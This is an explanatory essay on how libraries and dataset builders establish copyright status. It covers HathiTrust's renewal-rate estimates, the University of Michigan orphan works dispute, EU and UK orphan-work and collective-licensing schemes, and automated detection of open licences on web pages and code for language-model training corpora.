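The list of important books was incomplete. The team sampled 1,038 entries from the Copyright Office's separate volume of pamphlets. Most were advertisements, product manuals, telephone directories and the like, but 111 looked like books, such as children's books, textbooks and cookbooks. This suggests that the pamphlet volume contained about 4,100 books. The team therefore made a second estimate using the annual reports' larger totals for books proper, and got 26 percent for fiscal 1932 and 33 percent for fiscal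 1933.

| Source | What it counted | Total | Renewed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringer | all Class A registrations, fiscal 1932 | 57,065 | 3,942 | 7% |
| Wilkin | HathiTrust volumes from 1932 | 5,004 | 634 | 13% |
| Carlstone and colleagues | "important books", 1932 | 8,967 | 2,489 | 28% |
| Carlstone and colleagues | "books proper", fiscal 1932 | 13,460 | 3,533 | 26% |
| Carlstone and colleagues | "books proper", fiscal 1933 | 10,820 | 3,612 | 33% |

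The 28 percent figure is the most reliable of these because the team matched each renewal to a registration on the same list. The estimates for books alone are probably a little high because they count some renewals for pamphlets. The New York Public Library's estimate of 25 percent for 1923 to 1963 is close to all three.

HathiTrust's 13 percent is lower partly because its reviewers could not settle 1,544 of the 5,004 volumes. Among the volumes they did settle, the rate was 18 percent. Much of the remaining difference may come from unregistered books, which libraries hold but the Copyright Office's lists omit. An owner who had never registered a copyright was unlikely to renew it. The paper that corrected Ringer mistakenly gives HathiTrust's renewal rate as 51 percent, which is roughly the share of books that reviewers found to be in the public domain.

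The reliability of an empty search depends partly on the share of books that were renewed. Suppose a search misses one renewed book in 20. If owners renewed 7 percent of books, about 0.4 percent of the books for which the search found no renewal would still be in copyright. If owners renewed 28 percent, the share would be 1.9 percent, about five times as high, even with the same reviewers and database.

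Wilkin reports that some experts thought the 93 percent figure was useful even if it was wrong, because it might set off a "gold rush" of people looking for free books. By then the figure had appeared in a law textbook and on a university web page. A commercial guide to the public domain made a similar mistake when it applied Ringer's 15 percent rate for works of all kinds to everything published from 1923 to 1963.

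### Orphans with living authors

In 2011 the University of Michigan set out to open orphan works, books whose owners its staff could not find. CBS News reported that the candidates would come from the 46 percent of more than 135,000 reviewed volumes that were "in copyright". That share is close to the sum of the two closed categories in Levine's later totals, 16.6 percent in copyright and 29.8 percent undetermined, which suggests that it counted both. The pool therefore probably included many books that needed no permission.

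The library published a list of the supposed orphans and planned to keep each title on it for 90 days, so that owners could come forward before students could download the books. It meant to release 27 books on 13 October and another 140 from November, according to another CBS News report. On 12 September the Authors Guild, two foreign writers' groups and eight authors sued Michigan and four other universities.

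The Guild and its supporters then checked the list, and within days they had identified owners or found leads for 50 of 163 books, according to the Authors Guild's *University of Michigan suspends HathiTrust Orphan Works Project*. Four of the authors were alive, and one had signed an e-book deal that month. Two of the books were in print. For another 14 books, the searchers had identified the author's spouse or children, mostly from online obituaries.

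The Guild was suing the university, so it had an incentive to make the list look bad, and a lead is not a confirmed owner. A commentator quoted by infoDOCKET, a library news site, counted more strictly and found that at least four of the 166 books, or about 2.5 percent, were not orphans. They included *Adolescent Aggression* by the psychologist Albert Bandura and *The Lost Country* by J. R. Salamanca, who was among the authors suing. The count is a minimum because it covers only what people had confirmed in a few days with web searches, standard copyright databases and phone calls. If the living authors and close relatives the Guild found all held the rights, the rate would be at least 11 percent.

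On 16 September, four days after the lawsuit, Michigan suspended the project. In a statement quoted by Michigan Public's *U of M halts book digitization project after copyright questions surface* (2011), the library admitted "a number of errors, some of them serious" and called its pilot process flawed. It said it was looking for the gaps in its procedures but did not identify them. It also argued, correctly, that publishing the list had worked as intended, because owners had come forward and no reader had seen a page of a copyrighted book. The 90-day notice was a better safeguard than the search before it. But the notice worked this time because a writers' organisation with a lawsuit under way checked the titles, and most owners have no one to do that for them.

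A reviewer who looks for a copyright renewal searches a finite set of government records. If those records are complete, finding no renewal is good evidence that there wasn't one. No such register lists everyone who might have inherited a copyright. A searcher who finds no owner may have stopped too early, and a second searcher who stops at the same point will also find none.

Publishers Weekly's *HathiTrust Suspends Its Orphan Works Release* reported that HathiTrust had suspended the release indefinitely. Michigan's library director, Paul Courant, told The University Record, the university's newspaper, that the library would keep improving how it identified orphans. In October 2012 Judge Harold Baer ruled that the universities' mass digitization was fair use but declined to rule on the orphan works. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Pondering Next Steps in HathiTrust Lawsuit* reported the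 Guild's complaint that the universities had repeatedly promised to revive the programme. By then, the *Library Journal* column reports, HathiTrust had changed its aim. Researchers trying to show that a book's owner could not be found had kept finding owners, so HathiTrust began to build a database of owners and their contact details.

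## What did libraries do when they could not tell?

By 2016 HathiTrust's reviewers had left the copyright status of almost 30 percent of the American books they examined undetermined. Other libraries and archives had the same trouble with letters, posters and newspaper cuttings. Some withheld everything doubtful, and others put it online and waited to see whether anyone objected. Any policy will sometimes be wrong about a work, and the policies differ mainly in whether readers, the library or the copyright owner is harmed by the mistake.

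### Keeping the work closed

A book that reviewers marked undetermined, or und/nfi, stayed closed to readers until someone had time to look again. Adler and colleagues describe the verdict as a way for reviewers to set aside a hard book and move on to one they could settle.

Many of these books were there because of inserts. Suppose a book from 1952 reproduced *Love's Blossom*, a picture by the illustrator Bessie Pease Gutmann. The picture's copyright dated from 1927, and a renewal in 1955 extended it to the end of 2022. If nobody renewed the book's copyright, its text entered the public domain at the end of 1980, 42 years before the picture did. Reviewers therefore marked books with credited third-party material und/nfi, even when they had found no renewal for the book itself.

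Checking each picture was impractical. The Copyright Office's printed catalogues list the photographs whose owners renewed the copyright, but nobody had made an inventory showing what those photographs looked like. A reviewer checking a book with fifty photographs by several people would have had little but the credits to search with.

This rule closed more than 46,000 volumes in the review of American books alone. Probably few of them contained a protected picture. Owners renewed only 216 artworks and photographs in 1955 and 256 in 1956. At that pace, they would have renewed about 10,000 over the four decades in which pictures from 1923 to 1963 came up for renewal, and many of those never appeared in a book. The count misses some protected pictures, because a magazine's renewal could cover photographs first published in it, and many foreign pictures regained their US copyright in 1996. Adler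 and colleagues still think most of the inserts are in the public domain, and accept that other projects might choose a looser rule.

The review of state documents left 16,768 of 119,918 volumes undetermined. According to *HathiTrust Copyright Review of State Government Documents*, most were reprints or revised editions, and reviewers could not verify that the original had appeared without a copyright notice. When a book's status depended on when its authors died, a missing death date for just one of four authors could keep the whole book closed, even if that person had written very little of it.

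HathiTrust left dissertations out of its review because lawyers disagree about whether a typescript on a university library's shelf counts as published. If it does, a 1960 dissertation without a copyright notice is in the public domain. If it does not, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death. Adler and colleagues list a library's options in this position: ask each author for permission, research the copyright status and accept some mistakes, rely on fair use, or do nothing. They add that many institutions would see doing nothing as poor stewardship.

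When a library wrongly keeps a book closed, the harm falls almost entirely on readers, and there may be no owner who benefits. In February 2011 Wilkin estimated that half of the roughly five million books then in the collection were orphan works. The estimate assumed that librarians could reach the owners of only 10 percent of the books from 1923 to 1963, 20 percent of those from 1964 to 1977 and 40 percent of later ones. Wilkin admitted that the figures were largely guesses, but argued that opening orphan works would almost never cost anyone money. Goldman filed the article in court for the Authors Guild. By then the Guild had found owners for Michigan's supposed orphans, which gave it a strong reply.

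### Searching without reading

HathiTrust also indexed the words of closed books. Searching one of these books for a name returns the page numbers where it appears and the number of matches on each page, but none of the text. A historian can find which of several million books mention an obscure strike and then borrow the printed copies. If this kind of search is lawful even for books in copyright, the library does not need to know a book's status before indexing it.

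The Authors Guild argued that it was unlawful, since the universities had copied whole books without permission. On 10 June 2014 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against the Guild on this point in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust*. The judges went through the four fair use factors:

- **Purpose.** Authors write books for people to read, and a search index does something else with them. The court called it a "quintessentially transformative use".
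- **Nature of the work.** Copyright protects fiction more strongly than factual writing, and Goldman had counted 88 works of fiction among 116 books whose copyrights the plaintiffs owned. The judges gave this little weight because the use was transformative.
- **Amount.** The universities had copied every page, but an index cannot find words that it does not contain.
- **Market.** The authors said that they might one day have sold licences for search. The court held that lost licence fees count only if the new use replaces the original, and a list of page numbers does not replace a book.

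The authors also warned that hackers could steal the scans and put millions of books online. The judges took the danger seriously but found no evidence that a breach was likely, given the universities' security measures. Such a leak is the main way the policy could hurt owners, and a single one would affect a great many of them at once.

The court also let the libraries give readers with print disabilities the full text, although it did not consider that use transformative. It declined to rule on orphan works because Michigan had suspended its project and nobody knew what form a new one might take. The judgment therefore protects an index of books whose legal status is undetermined, but leaves open whether a library may give everyone access to them.

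In a Library Journal column written before either ruling, an advisory board member called the lawsuit "silly" and said that no legitimate copyright holder had reason to feel threatened. This claim is more convincing for the index than for the orphan works list, which had included books by living authors.

### Looking for the owner

In 2012 the EU passed a law that lets public libraries, museums, archives and broadcasters put an orphan work online after a "diligent search" for its owner has failed. The institution records the search in a database run by the EU's Intellectual Property Office, and the work then counts as an orphan in every member state. An owner who turns up can end this status and claim fair compensation from the institution. The law covers writings, films and sound recordings, and pictures embedded in them, but not standalone photographs or drawings.

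Each country decides which sources a searcher must consult. The European Commission's *Report on the application of the "Orphan Works Directive" 2012/28/EU* (2022) found that the national lists ranged from 25 sources in Finland to 229 in Germany, and that some countries required searchers to check every source listed. Libraries complained that some sources were irrelevant or impossible to consult. EnDOW (2020), a research project on sharing searches among volunteers, found that little more than half of the sources in its sample were freely available online.

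Few institutions used the EU's Orphan Works Directive. In October 2022 the database of registered orphan works held 7,597 works and had 122 active users. It was larger before Brexit, when British organisations supplied 61 percent of the entries. Wolters Kluwer's *The Orphan Works Directive is broken but the Commission won't fix it* quotes a study for the Commission that calls the registered works a "tiny proportion" of the orphans in European collections.

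The Commission found that owners rarely reappeared. Of 40 respondents who could answer the question, 53 percent said owners never ended a work's orphan status and 32 percent said they rarely did. Some took this as proof that the searches were thorough, but others said owners seldom know anyone is using their work. The survey cannot show which explanation is right. A better test of thoroughness would be for someone else to repeat a sample of the searches, as the Authors Guild in effect did with Michigan's list.

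Britain added a licensing scheme in 2014. The applicant makes the same kind of search, but the government's Intellectual Property Office checks it and sells a licence, which lasts seven years and applies only in the UK. The scheme covers commercial uses and any type of work, including single photographs. If the owner appears, the office pays them the licence fee, and the licensee can keep using the work until the licence ends. Users therefore pay in advance for every work, even if its owner never comes forward.

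Stobo, Patterson and colleagues (2018), in *'I should like you to see them some time'*, tried both routes on the scrapbooks of the Scottish poet Edwin Morgan. Morgan filled 16 volumes with newspaper cuttings, photographs and other scraps, which the team estimated to contain 51,480 copyright works. In a sample of 432 works, half were definite orphans. One was a small cartoon signed "Paton". The project officer searched the web, contacted a cartoon archive and a magazine, and asked on a cartoonists' forum, but learned nothing about who Paton was. Even the application required a guess about who owned the copyright, since it might have been the newspaper rather than Paton.

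The Paton licence took two hours and twenty minutes of work. The British route took an average of 138 minutes per item for five test items, and the EU route about 32 minutes for five others. Ten items are too few for a precise comparison, and the British searches were longer. The team calculated that using the two schemes for all the orphans in the scrapbooks would cost about £180,000 and take one person nearly eight years.

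Clearing books is not much faster. *Seeking New Landscapes* (Stratton, 2011) reports a British Library study of 140 books published between 1870 and 2010, ten from each decade. Researchers spent an average of four hours per book establishing its copyright status, looking for the owner and asking for permission. They classed 31 percent of the books as orphans, and the share was highest among books from the 1980s. They sought permission for about 102 books and got it for about 17. At that rate, one person would need more than 1,000 years to clear 500,000 books.

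The study also tested ARROW, an EU-funded system that automatically queries library and publishers' databases. Staff spent less than five minutes on each title. At first ARROW matched the researchers' copyright status for only 51 percent of the books, and improvements later raised this to 69 percent. The final result of the attempt to clear rights was the same in 92 percent of cases. As when two HathiTrust reviewers agree, this does not show that either search was right.

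Stobo and colleagues also compiled earlier studies. The table shows some of them, with several of the times estimated from salary costs.

| Collection | Works | Staff time per work | Owner not identified or found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University, books | 277 | 3.4 hours | 19% |
| UK National Archives, legal documents | 1,114 | 5.8 hours | 35% |
| Victoria and Albert Museum, political posters | 1,189 | 28 minutes | 47% |
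| Wellcome Library, posters | 1,400 | 4.3 hours | 78% |
| University of Michigan, AIDS research papers | 5,254 | 19 minutes | 13% |

The Wellcome Library spent nine times as long on each poster and found a smaller share of owners, though the two poster collections may have differed a lot. Search time depends partly on when the searchers decide to stop. The German National Library limited its searches in advance to seven minutes for each of 22,275 books by writers in exile from 1930 to 1950. A limit like this makes large projects possible, but a book whose owner would have taken eight minutes to find is treated as an orphan.

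### Licensing everything at once

With a collective licence, a library doesn't need to search for the owner of each book. Organisations that collect royalties for many authors or publishers can license the library to show whole classes of books, and in some countries the law extends the licence to owners who never joined the organisation. Owners who object can withdraw their works.

The best-known example is the National Library of Norway, which began putting books online in 2009 under an agreement with Kopinor, the organization that represents Norwegian authors and publishers. A later version covered books published up to the end of 2000, including books whose copyright owners are not Kopinor members. Readers need a Norwegian internet address, and the library pays Kopinor a fee for each page it makes available.

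Some authors object to being represented by an organisation they never joined. Two French writers challenged a French law that transferred digital rights in out-of-print books to a collecting society unless the owner objected within six months. In 2016 the EU's highest court ruled in their favour because the law did not ensure that each author was told about the transfer. Article 8 of the 2019 copyright directive then explicitly allowed collecting societies to license the works of non-members, but only to cultural institutions for non-commercial use, and only if the works were no longer on sale or had never been sold. The institution must register each work on a public website six months before putting it online, and owners can opt out at any time. If no organisation is representative enough to grant a licence, the institution can use the work without one.

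Libraries have used this law far more than the one on orphans. By April 2026 they had registered 2.72 million works, more than 350 times the number in the orphan database in 2022. But nearly all of the entries came from Slovakia, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Germany, according to *Barriers to licensing out-of-commerce works under Article 8* (Dreyling, 2026). The report is based on a meeting of seven practitioners from six countries and comes from Communia, which campaigns for wider access to culture, so it mostly gives the libraries' side. *The failure of Article 8 DSM* (Zeinstra, 2025), also written for Communia, says that tens of millions of 20th-century works are still inaccessible online.

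In Germany, governments and two collecting societies took four years to agree on terms for written works. They disagreed mainly about payment and the use of the works for scientific research involving AI. The fee is up to €50 for a book from the late 1980s and €12.50 for one more than 70 years old. A million of the older books would cost €12.5 million. The German National Library's representative said such prices made mass digitisation unfeasible. Dutch institutions have to keep paying, and may have to remove works from their websites if they do not renew a licence.

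A collecting society can also refuse a licence. A Swedish university library asked for one in 2024, and the society eventually replied that it had no mandate from owners to offer one and did not plan to. The library could not use the exception either, because the society was probably representative. Slovenia has no collecting society for literary works, so its national library can rely on the exception, but it checks each title and documents the result.

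Inserts also complicate licensing. A Dutch institution agreed a licence with one collecting society for works that combined several kinds of material, and a different society then threatened to sue. An Austrian library with a licence for texts did not know whether it also needed one for the illustrations.

Some recent licences require the library to opt the works out of commercial data mining under Article 4, the EU rule that many AI developers rely on. A book may therefore carry an opt-out that its copyright owner never requested. Practitioners in Dreyling's study doubted that a collecting society could make that choice for owners who had never joined it. They were also unsure which machine-readable signal to use and whether they had to block crawlers.

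Under a collective licence, the library and its public funders bear much of the cost of uncertainty, since they also pay for books whose owners nobody will find. The only burden on an owner who would have refused is having to notice the registration and object.

### Publishing and waiting for complaints

The University of North Carolina library wanted to put online the papers of Thomas E. Watson, a Populist politician from Georgia who died in 1922. It tried to find the copyright holders before giving up. Dickson (2010), in *Due Diligence, Futile Effort*, describes the attempt to clear the rights to 8,434 letters and other documents written by more than 3,300 people. Unpublished letters are protected until 70 years after the writer's death, so the staff needed to know which writers had died before 1939.

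The staff looked the names up in census records, biographical directories and similar sources, and found no dates for 48 percent of the writers. Another 33 percent had died after 1939, so their letters could still be protected. The staff then looked for heirs. They learned that 50 of the writers had papers in other archives and asked those archives for contacts, but got usable addresses for only two. A database of literary estates supplied two more. The library sent four requests and got three back, which gave it permission for four letters.

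The work took more than 450 hours over nine months and cost about $8,000, or $2,000 for each letter. Under a strict reading of the law, the library could have published only 35 percent of the correspondence. Instead, its lawyers accepted the risk of putting all of it online as fair use, with a promise to quickly remove anything an owner challenged. The collection went online in autumn 2009, and no owner had contacted the library by the time Dickson wrote the article the following year.

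Dickson argues that the letters had no commercial market to damage and that a research collection serves a different purpose from private correspondence. US law also limits the damages libraries might owe. The owner of an unregistered letter can usually claim only actual losses, which would be tiny. If a non-profit educational institution had reasonable grounds to think its use was fair, a court must also waive the fixed damages the law otherwise allows. An owner would probably spend more on a lawsuit than they could recover.

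OCLC, the library cooperative behind WorldCat, encouraged this approach in a one-page guide, "Well-intentioned practice". It advises archivists to assess rights for a whole collection or series instead of each letter, document their decisions, and adopt a generous takedown policy. *Undue Diligence* (2010), the programme for an OCLC Research seminar on "low risk strategies", lists Dickson as a speaker. Another speaker, the copyright specialist Peter Hirtle, argued in *Undue Diligence?* (2010) that archivists had put so little online because of their own habits as well as a lack of money.

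In 2012 the Association of Research Libraries published a code of best practices in fair use. Under the code, according to Stobo and colleagues, libraries could digitise special collections and make them available where the material was not created for commercial purposes. Librarians wrote the code to describe what their profession considers fair, so it is useful evidence of good faith but doesn't bind courts or copyright owners.

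Some British institutions also preferred to manage the risk themselves. In 2015 the Wellcome Library, the National Portrait Gallery and the Tate were reportedly keeping their own policies instead of using the new orphan works laws. Stobo and colleagues put their sample of Morgan's scrapbooks online in 2017, relying on British exceptions for quotation and non-commercial research. Some owners had asked for fees of £15 to £1,300 an item. The team refused to pay and published those works anyway, partly "as a statement". Uncertainty could not justify this, because the owners were known and had set a price.

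The team had received no complaints when it wrote its article. Together with the Watson papers and HathiTrust's experience with inserts, this suggests that complaints about old, non-commercial material are rare. But the evidence covers short periods and comes from institutions that took the risk, not from libraries that stayed cautious because they expected trouble. In the Netherlands, a visual artists' collecting society threatened to sue a local archive over photographs the archive had put online without permission.

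Takedown leaves the owner to discover the mistake and ask for a remedy, and a library cannot recall copies that other people saved before it removed the work. Rightsholders' organisations told the European Commission that a work loses all its future value once it is online. That seems exaggerated for a business letter from 1910, but more plausible for a photograph that its owner could still sell. Photographers also worry that images often lose their credits and other embedded data as they circulate, so that a picture with a living owner looks like an orphan work.

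Libraries can at least tell users how much they know about a work's copyright status. In 2016 Europeana, the EU's portal to digitized collections, and the Digital Public Library of America launched RightsStatements.org, which offers standard machine-readable labels. "Copyright Not Evaluated" means that nobody has checked. "Copyright Undetermined" means that the institution checked but could not reach a conclusion. "No Known Copyright" means that the institution has reason to believe the work is out of copyright but cannot be certain. Another label marks works that are in copyright but whose owners cannot be found. The institutions do not guarantee any of these labels, so a publisher who reprints a "No Known Copyright" photograph bears the risk that an owner will appear.

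## Can software recognise openly licensed web pages?

HathiTrust's software could sort books because librarians had already recorded when and where each one was published. The web has no such catalogue, but some pages carry a licence, usually a line or badge near the bottom that links to Creative Commons. Dataset builders who accept only text shown to be free to use have written software to look for these licences. Finding a licence is fairly easy, but it is harder to work out which words on the page it covers, and the page alone cannot show whether the person who posted the text had the right to license it.

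### Searching for licence links

Most of this work starts from Common Crawl, a non-profit that saves copies of billions of web pages and gives them away in batches called snapshots. The simplest filter searches each page's code for a pattern of characters. This suits Creative Commons licences because each has its own web address containing an abbreviation, such as "by" for CC BY or "by-sa" for CC BY-SA. CC BY-SA is a share-alike licence, which requires anyone who changes the work to release the result on the same terms.

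Habernal, Zayed and Gurevych (2016), in *C4Corpus*, used automatic licence identification to extract 12 million pages, or 0.6 percent, from a crawl of about 2 billion addresses. This share is only a rough guide to how much of the web is open, because the team removed duplicates and counted every Creative Commons licence, including non-commercial ones.

Nine years later, *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) adapted the same pattern. The Common Pile is an eight-terabyte collection of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including web pages. The team searched 52 snapshots from 2013 to 2024 for CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0, which owners use to give up their copyright.

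The team expected many false accepts, so people checked the 1,000 websites with the most matching text. They kept the 537 sites where the licence applied to all of the text. The team dropped the other 463 and all the unchecked sites, which had less matching text.

So the pattern had picked out the wrong thing, or only part of the right thing, on 46 percent of the largest sites. That figure counts sites, not wrongly accepted pages. Some sites may have failed because the licence covered only their photographs. Others may have licensed only some of their articles, in which case the check also threw out openly licensed text.

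The 537 sites supplied about 51 million pages, an average of about 95,000 each. Each decision about a site therefore covered far more text than a library reviewer's decision about a book, and a mistake could let in just as much. After the team removed duplicates, low-quality pages and text in other languages, fewer than 7 million pages remained, or roughly 14.5 billion tokens.

### When open pages are rare

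In the earlier invented example, 5 percent of the pages were free, and more than half of the pages the filter accepted were restricted. Suppose instead that 1 percent of a million pages are open, close to the share C4Corpus found, and that better software finds 90 percent of the open pages and wrongly accepts 1 percent of the rest.

| | Open pages | Other pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the crawl | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
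| Accepted | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Rejected | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |

Fifty-two percent of the accepted pages are restricted. Finding more of the open pages would hardly help, because software that found all 10,000 would still accept 9,900 restricted ones. The error rate on the 990,000 restricted pages matters far more. To bring restricted pages down to 1 percent of the collection, the software could accept only about one in 11,000 of them. Alternatively, someone could check the 18,900 accepted pages, but they would have to catch about 99 percent of the restricted ones without discarding any open ones.

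The example assumes that errors on different pages are independent, but real errors cluster by site. If a site credits a designer for its CC BY icons at the bottom of every page, software that mistakes the credit for the page's own licence can wrongly accept thousands of pages. This clustering adds to the number of errors but makes them easier to find, because a person has to check the site only once.

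### Reading the structure of the page

A licence link in the middle of an article may apply to a photograph, while one in the site's footer more likely covers everything. van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, describe a tool that uses this difference to produce the Common Crawl Creative Commons Corpus (C5).

The software splits a page into its head (which holds information for browsers and search engines), body and footer. It then looks for licences in several forms, including tags in the head, blocks of structured data and ordinary links. It records where each licence appears and in what form, and notes whether any conflict. It also ranks them, placing a licence tag in the head above a link in the body.

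C5 labels pages and leaves users to decide what to do with them. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, false positives may occur because the labels depend on whether a page links to a licence. The documentation also lists storing the words on either side of the licence as unfinished work. Those words would often show whether a label is correct, as in a footer that van Oort and colleagues say misleads the software: "Icons used on this website were licensed under a CC-BY license".

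The first release covered seven snapshots and eight languages. It contained 148 million documents and 149 billion tokens, of which 2.76 billion were Dutch. The Dutch text was the part that mattered to GPT-NL, a government-funded project to train a Dutch language model. Its team wanted no false accepts at all and filtered the collection in three steps:

1. They grouped the pages by website and removed those without CC BY, CC0 or a public domain mark.
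2. They kept only pages with the licence in the header or footer.
3. They sorted the remaining sites by size, checked by hand those with more than 250,000 words, and kept the ones whose licence they could confirm.

About 37 million words were left, which the project counts as about 40 million tokens. That is around 1.5 percent of the Dutch text in C5.

The 98.5 percent that was removed includes correctly labelled pages. The first step removed every page under a share-alike or non-commercial licence, even if the licence was clearly marked. This excluded all of Wikipedia, which shows a share-alike licence on every page. The second step removed correctly labelled pages whose licence appeared in the body, and the third removed every small site without examining it. The project also removed duplicates, which C5 contains because crawlers revisit the same pages.

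Van Oort and colleagues give no counts between the steps, so the paper doesn't show how much of the loss each cause explains. Even if every Dutch page had appeared in all seven snapshots, removing the repeats would have left about 390 million tokens, ten times what survived. The rest of the drop comes from some mixture of licence choice, small sites, copies at different addresses and wrong labels. All of C5 is public, so someone could estimate how many labels are wrong by reading a random sample of the Dutch pages.

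### Trusted sites and keywords

Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, worked mostly from lists of websites. Besides web pages, their corpus of 211 billion tokens includes code, scientific papers and a large amount of machine-written text. The team searched existing web datasets for pages and accepted a page for one of three reasons.

One was that the page came from a government or an international organisation. Two of the authors looked at each site, because a simple rule such as "ends in .gov" would miss other countries' endings and could let in spam sites that imitate official addresses. Another was that the page belonged to one of about 50 openly licensed sites, including Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and the documentation of many programming tools. The same two authors, one of whom has a legal background, had confirmed each site's licence in its terms of use.

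The last reason for accepting a document was a keyword. The software looked for phrases such as "CC-BY-SA" and rejected documents that also contained phrases such as "all rights reserved". This is the weakest of the three reasons. An article that explains Creative Commons licences would contain the right words without being under one. The exclusion phrases can also fail, since a copyrighted page may print no notice. If a page did print one, it was probably in the footer. Programs that turn web pages into training text often remove footers, so the phrase may have been gone before the MixtureVitae software searched for it.

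A filter that trusts a site accepts everything on it. The list of 50 includes Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias about films, games and television series. If a fan has posted the full transcript of an episode there, it enters the corpus under the site's licence. The Common Pile faced the same problem with about 330,000 wikis whose archive records gave an open licence, and removed those that appeared to consist largely of song lyrics or transcripts.

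Kandpal and colleagues sometimes required two pieces of evidence. They kept a book from an index of open-access publishers only if the index listed an open licence for it and its opening or closing pages contained one of a list of approved licence statements. Either source can be wrong, but the two are less likely to be wrong in the same way.

### Licences on code

Code is the easiest kind of text to sort by licence. Programmers usually put the licence in a separate file at the top of the project, and most copy a standard text such as the MIT licence word for word. Software can compare that file with a library of known licences. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, an announcement of the corpus it helped to build, the non-profit lab EleutherAI reports that automatic tools are not reliable enough, with code as the notable exception.

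The first version of The Stack, a very large code dataset, kept a project if it had a clear permissive licence at the top level. Nguyen and colleagues, who took 26.6 billion tokens from it, acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that every file is permissively licensed. A project under the MIT licence may include someone else's library under stricter terms, and the rule lets in both.

The second version ran a licence scanner called ScanCode, but the release still included files with no licence. The Common Pile therefore went back to the scanner's results for each file, and used a project with several detected licences only if all of them were open. This gave 218 million files, nearly two thirds of the Common Pile by size, so most of the corpus relies on automatic detection. People read the sites behind the much smaller web portion.

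The scanner reads what the uploader declared. It cannot tell whether the uploader wrote the code.

### How the labels go wrong

The most common problem on web pages is a licence that covers only part of the page, such as the icons or a single picture. HathiTrust's reviewers set aside 46,000 American books because of the reverse problem, in which the main text is free but something inserted in it is not. That problem also occurs on the web. Kandpal and colleagues note that American government publications may quote books that are still in copyright.

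The software also misses some openly licensed pages. Many owners show their licence as an image badge, which a text search for "CC BY" cannot detect. A search for licence addresses finds the badge only if it is also a link. These false rejects leave the builder with less text but create no legal risk, which is perhaps why nobody has counted them carefully.

Some licence notices have no clear meaning. Kandpal and colleagues found contradictory ones, such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY", and made-up ones, such as "Licensed under MIT-ish terms". MixtureVitae's keyword rule would reject the contradictory example. That would be a mistake if the owner meant the CC-BY licence to apply, but even a person reading the page may not be able to tell.

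Licence laundering is the hardest to detect, because the notice is clear and the page looks like a correctly licensed one. YouTube lets uploaders choose between its standard licence and CC BY. In the talk *Building Public Data for LLMs*, EleutherAI's director, Biderman, lists clips from *Breaking Bad*, complete episodes of *Sailor Moon* and long scenes from an *Avengers* film, all posted as CC BY. The uploaders may not have meant any harm, since many people do not know what the option does.

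The Common Pile gave up on judging videos one at a time and instead picked more than 2,000 channels that consistently publish their own material. Many are run by professional bodies, governments or universities, which have reason to get their licences right. The project checked that the channels were genuine, took only the videos marked CC BY, and looked at a sample. If it found one bad video, it removed the whole channel. That left 1.1 million videos with 470,000 hours of speech.

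Laundered text can also spread from one corpus to another. The Common Pile's builders rejected YouTube Commons, a collection of transcripts, because they could not be confident of its licences, and Biderman says that its error rate is high. MixtureVitae includes it, and so does the GPT-NL corpus, which machine-translated it into Dutch. Translating a text does not remove the original owner's rights. The translated transcripts contain 6.2 billion tokens, about 150 times as many as the web text that the GPT-NL team strictly filtered. The GPT-NL corpus also has 48 billion English tokens from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers that Kandpal and colleagues excluded because its licence data is unreliable.

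A dataset's licence can mislead people about the legal status of its contents. Someone who assembles a corpus may own rights in the selection and arrangement and can license those, but that licence does not cover the documents themselves. FineWeb and Dolma, two widely used collections of web text, carry an open licence of this kind, although their pages mostly belong to the people who wrote them. Conversely, Biderman gives the example of a Harvard collection that consists entirely of public domain books but comes with restrictions on its use.

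### How often are the labels wrong?

The best-known measurement comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data comes from. In 2024, it reported on an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, finding that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70 percent of the time and had error rates above 50 percent. Biderman adds that the labels were often wrong even about whether commercial use was allowed. Most of the datasets were built to teach models particular tasks, so the figures do not carry over to web pages, but they do show how licence information can be lost or misstated when people copy and repost material.

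The closest thing to a later audit of web pages is the Common Pile's own check, in which 463 of 1,000 sites failed. The check covered only the largest sites, and smaller ones may have a higher or lower failure rate. Kandpal and colleagues do not report how often two people disagreed about a site, or how many of the 537 that passed would fail a second reading. Their paper therefore gives an error rate for the pattern but not for the finished collection.

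EleutherAI also tried using AI models as reviewers, but Biderman reports that both older software and AI tools were unreliable at recognising licences. Frontier models had trouble with badges, and many AI agents could not see the sidebars and footers where licences usually appear. The team settled on having people and AI tools audit the same sites. When they disagreed, another person decided, and the human auditor was usually right.

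These were 2025 models. Newer ones are much better at browsing and reading images, so they may now do well on badges and footers. They would still struggle with laundering, because the evidence is elsewhere on the web. A capable agent could search for an earlier copy of a suspicious text, but that takes far more computation than reading one page.

The human reviewers first asked whether they could use a source. When the team told them to look for a reason to disqualify it instead, they accepted less text, and Biderman says the results became massively more reliable. There is no figure for either effect. HathiTrust's review also leaned towards exclusion.

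### How much risk to accept

The builders of these corpora also disagree about which texts they want.

| Material | GPT-NL | Common Pile | MixtureVitae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, under a share-alike licence | no | yes | yes |
| YouTube Commons transcripts | yes, translated | no | yes |
| Machine-written text | only rewritten or translated from known sources | no | yes, from permissively licensed models and sources |
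| Code | four common licences | every licence found in the project must be open | permissive licence at the top of the project |

Nguyen and colleagues argue for accepting some legal risk. They sort their sources into three tiers. The safest is explicitly openly licensed or in the public domain, the second is mostly code from The Stack, and the third is government material. About 11 billion tokens come from the websites of governments other than the US federal government, and this text may well be in copyright. They defend using it with arguments based on American fair use: governments publish these pages for the public to read, the dataset is free, the content is mostly announcements, and copying it is unlikely to lose any government a sale. They also cite the EU's exception for text and data mining, and the 2025 rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta. They defend including code on practical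 grounds, writing that training a strong open code model without The Stack would be "nearly impossible".

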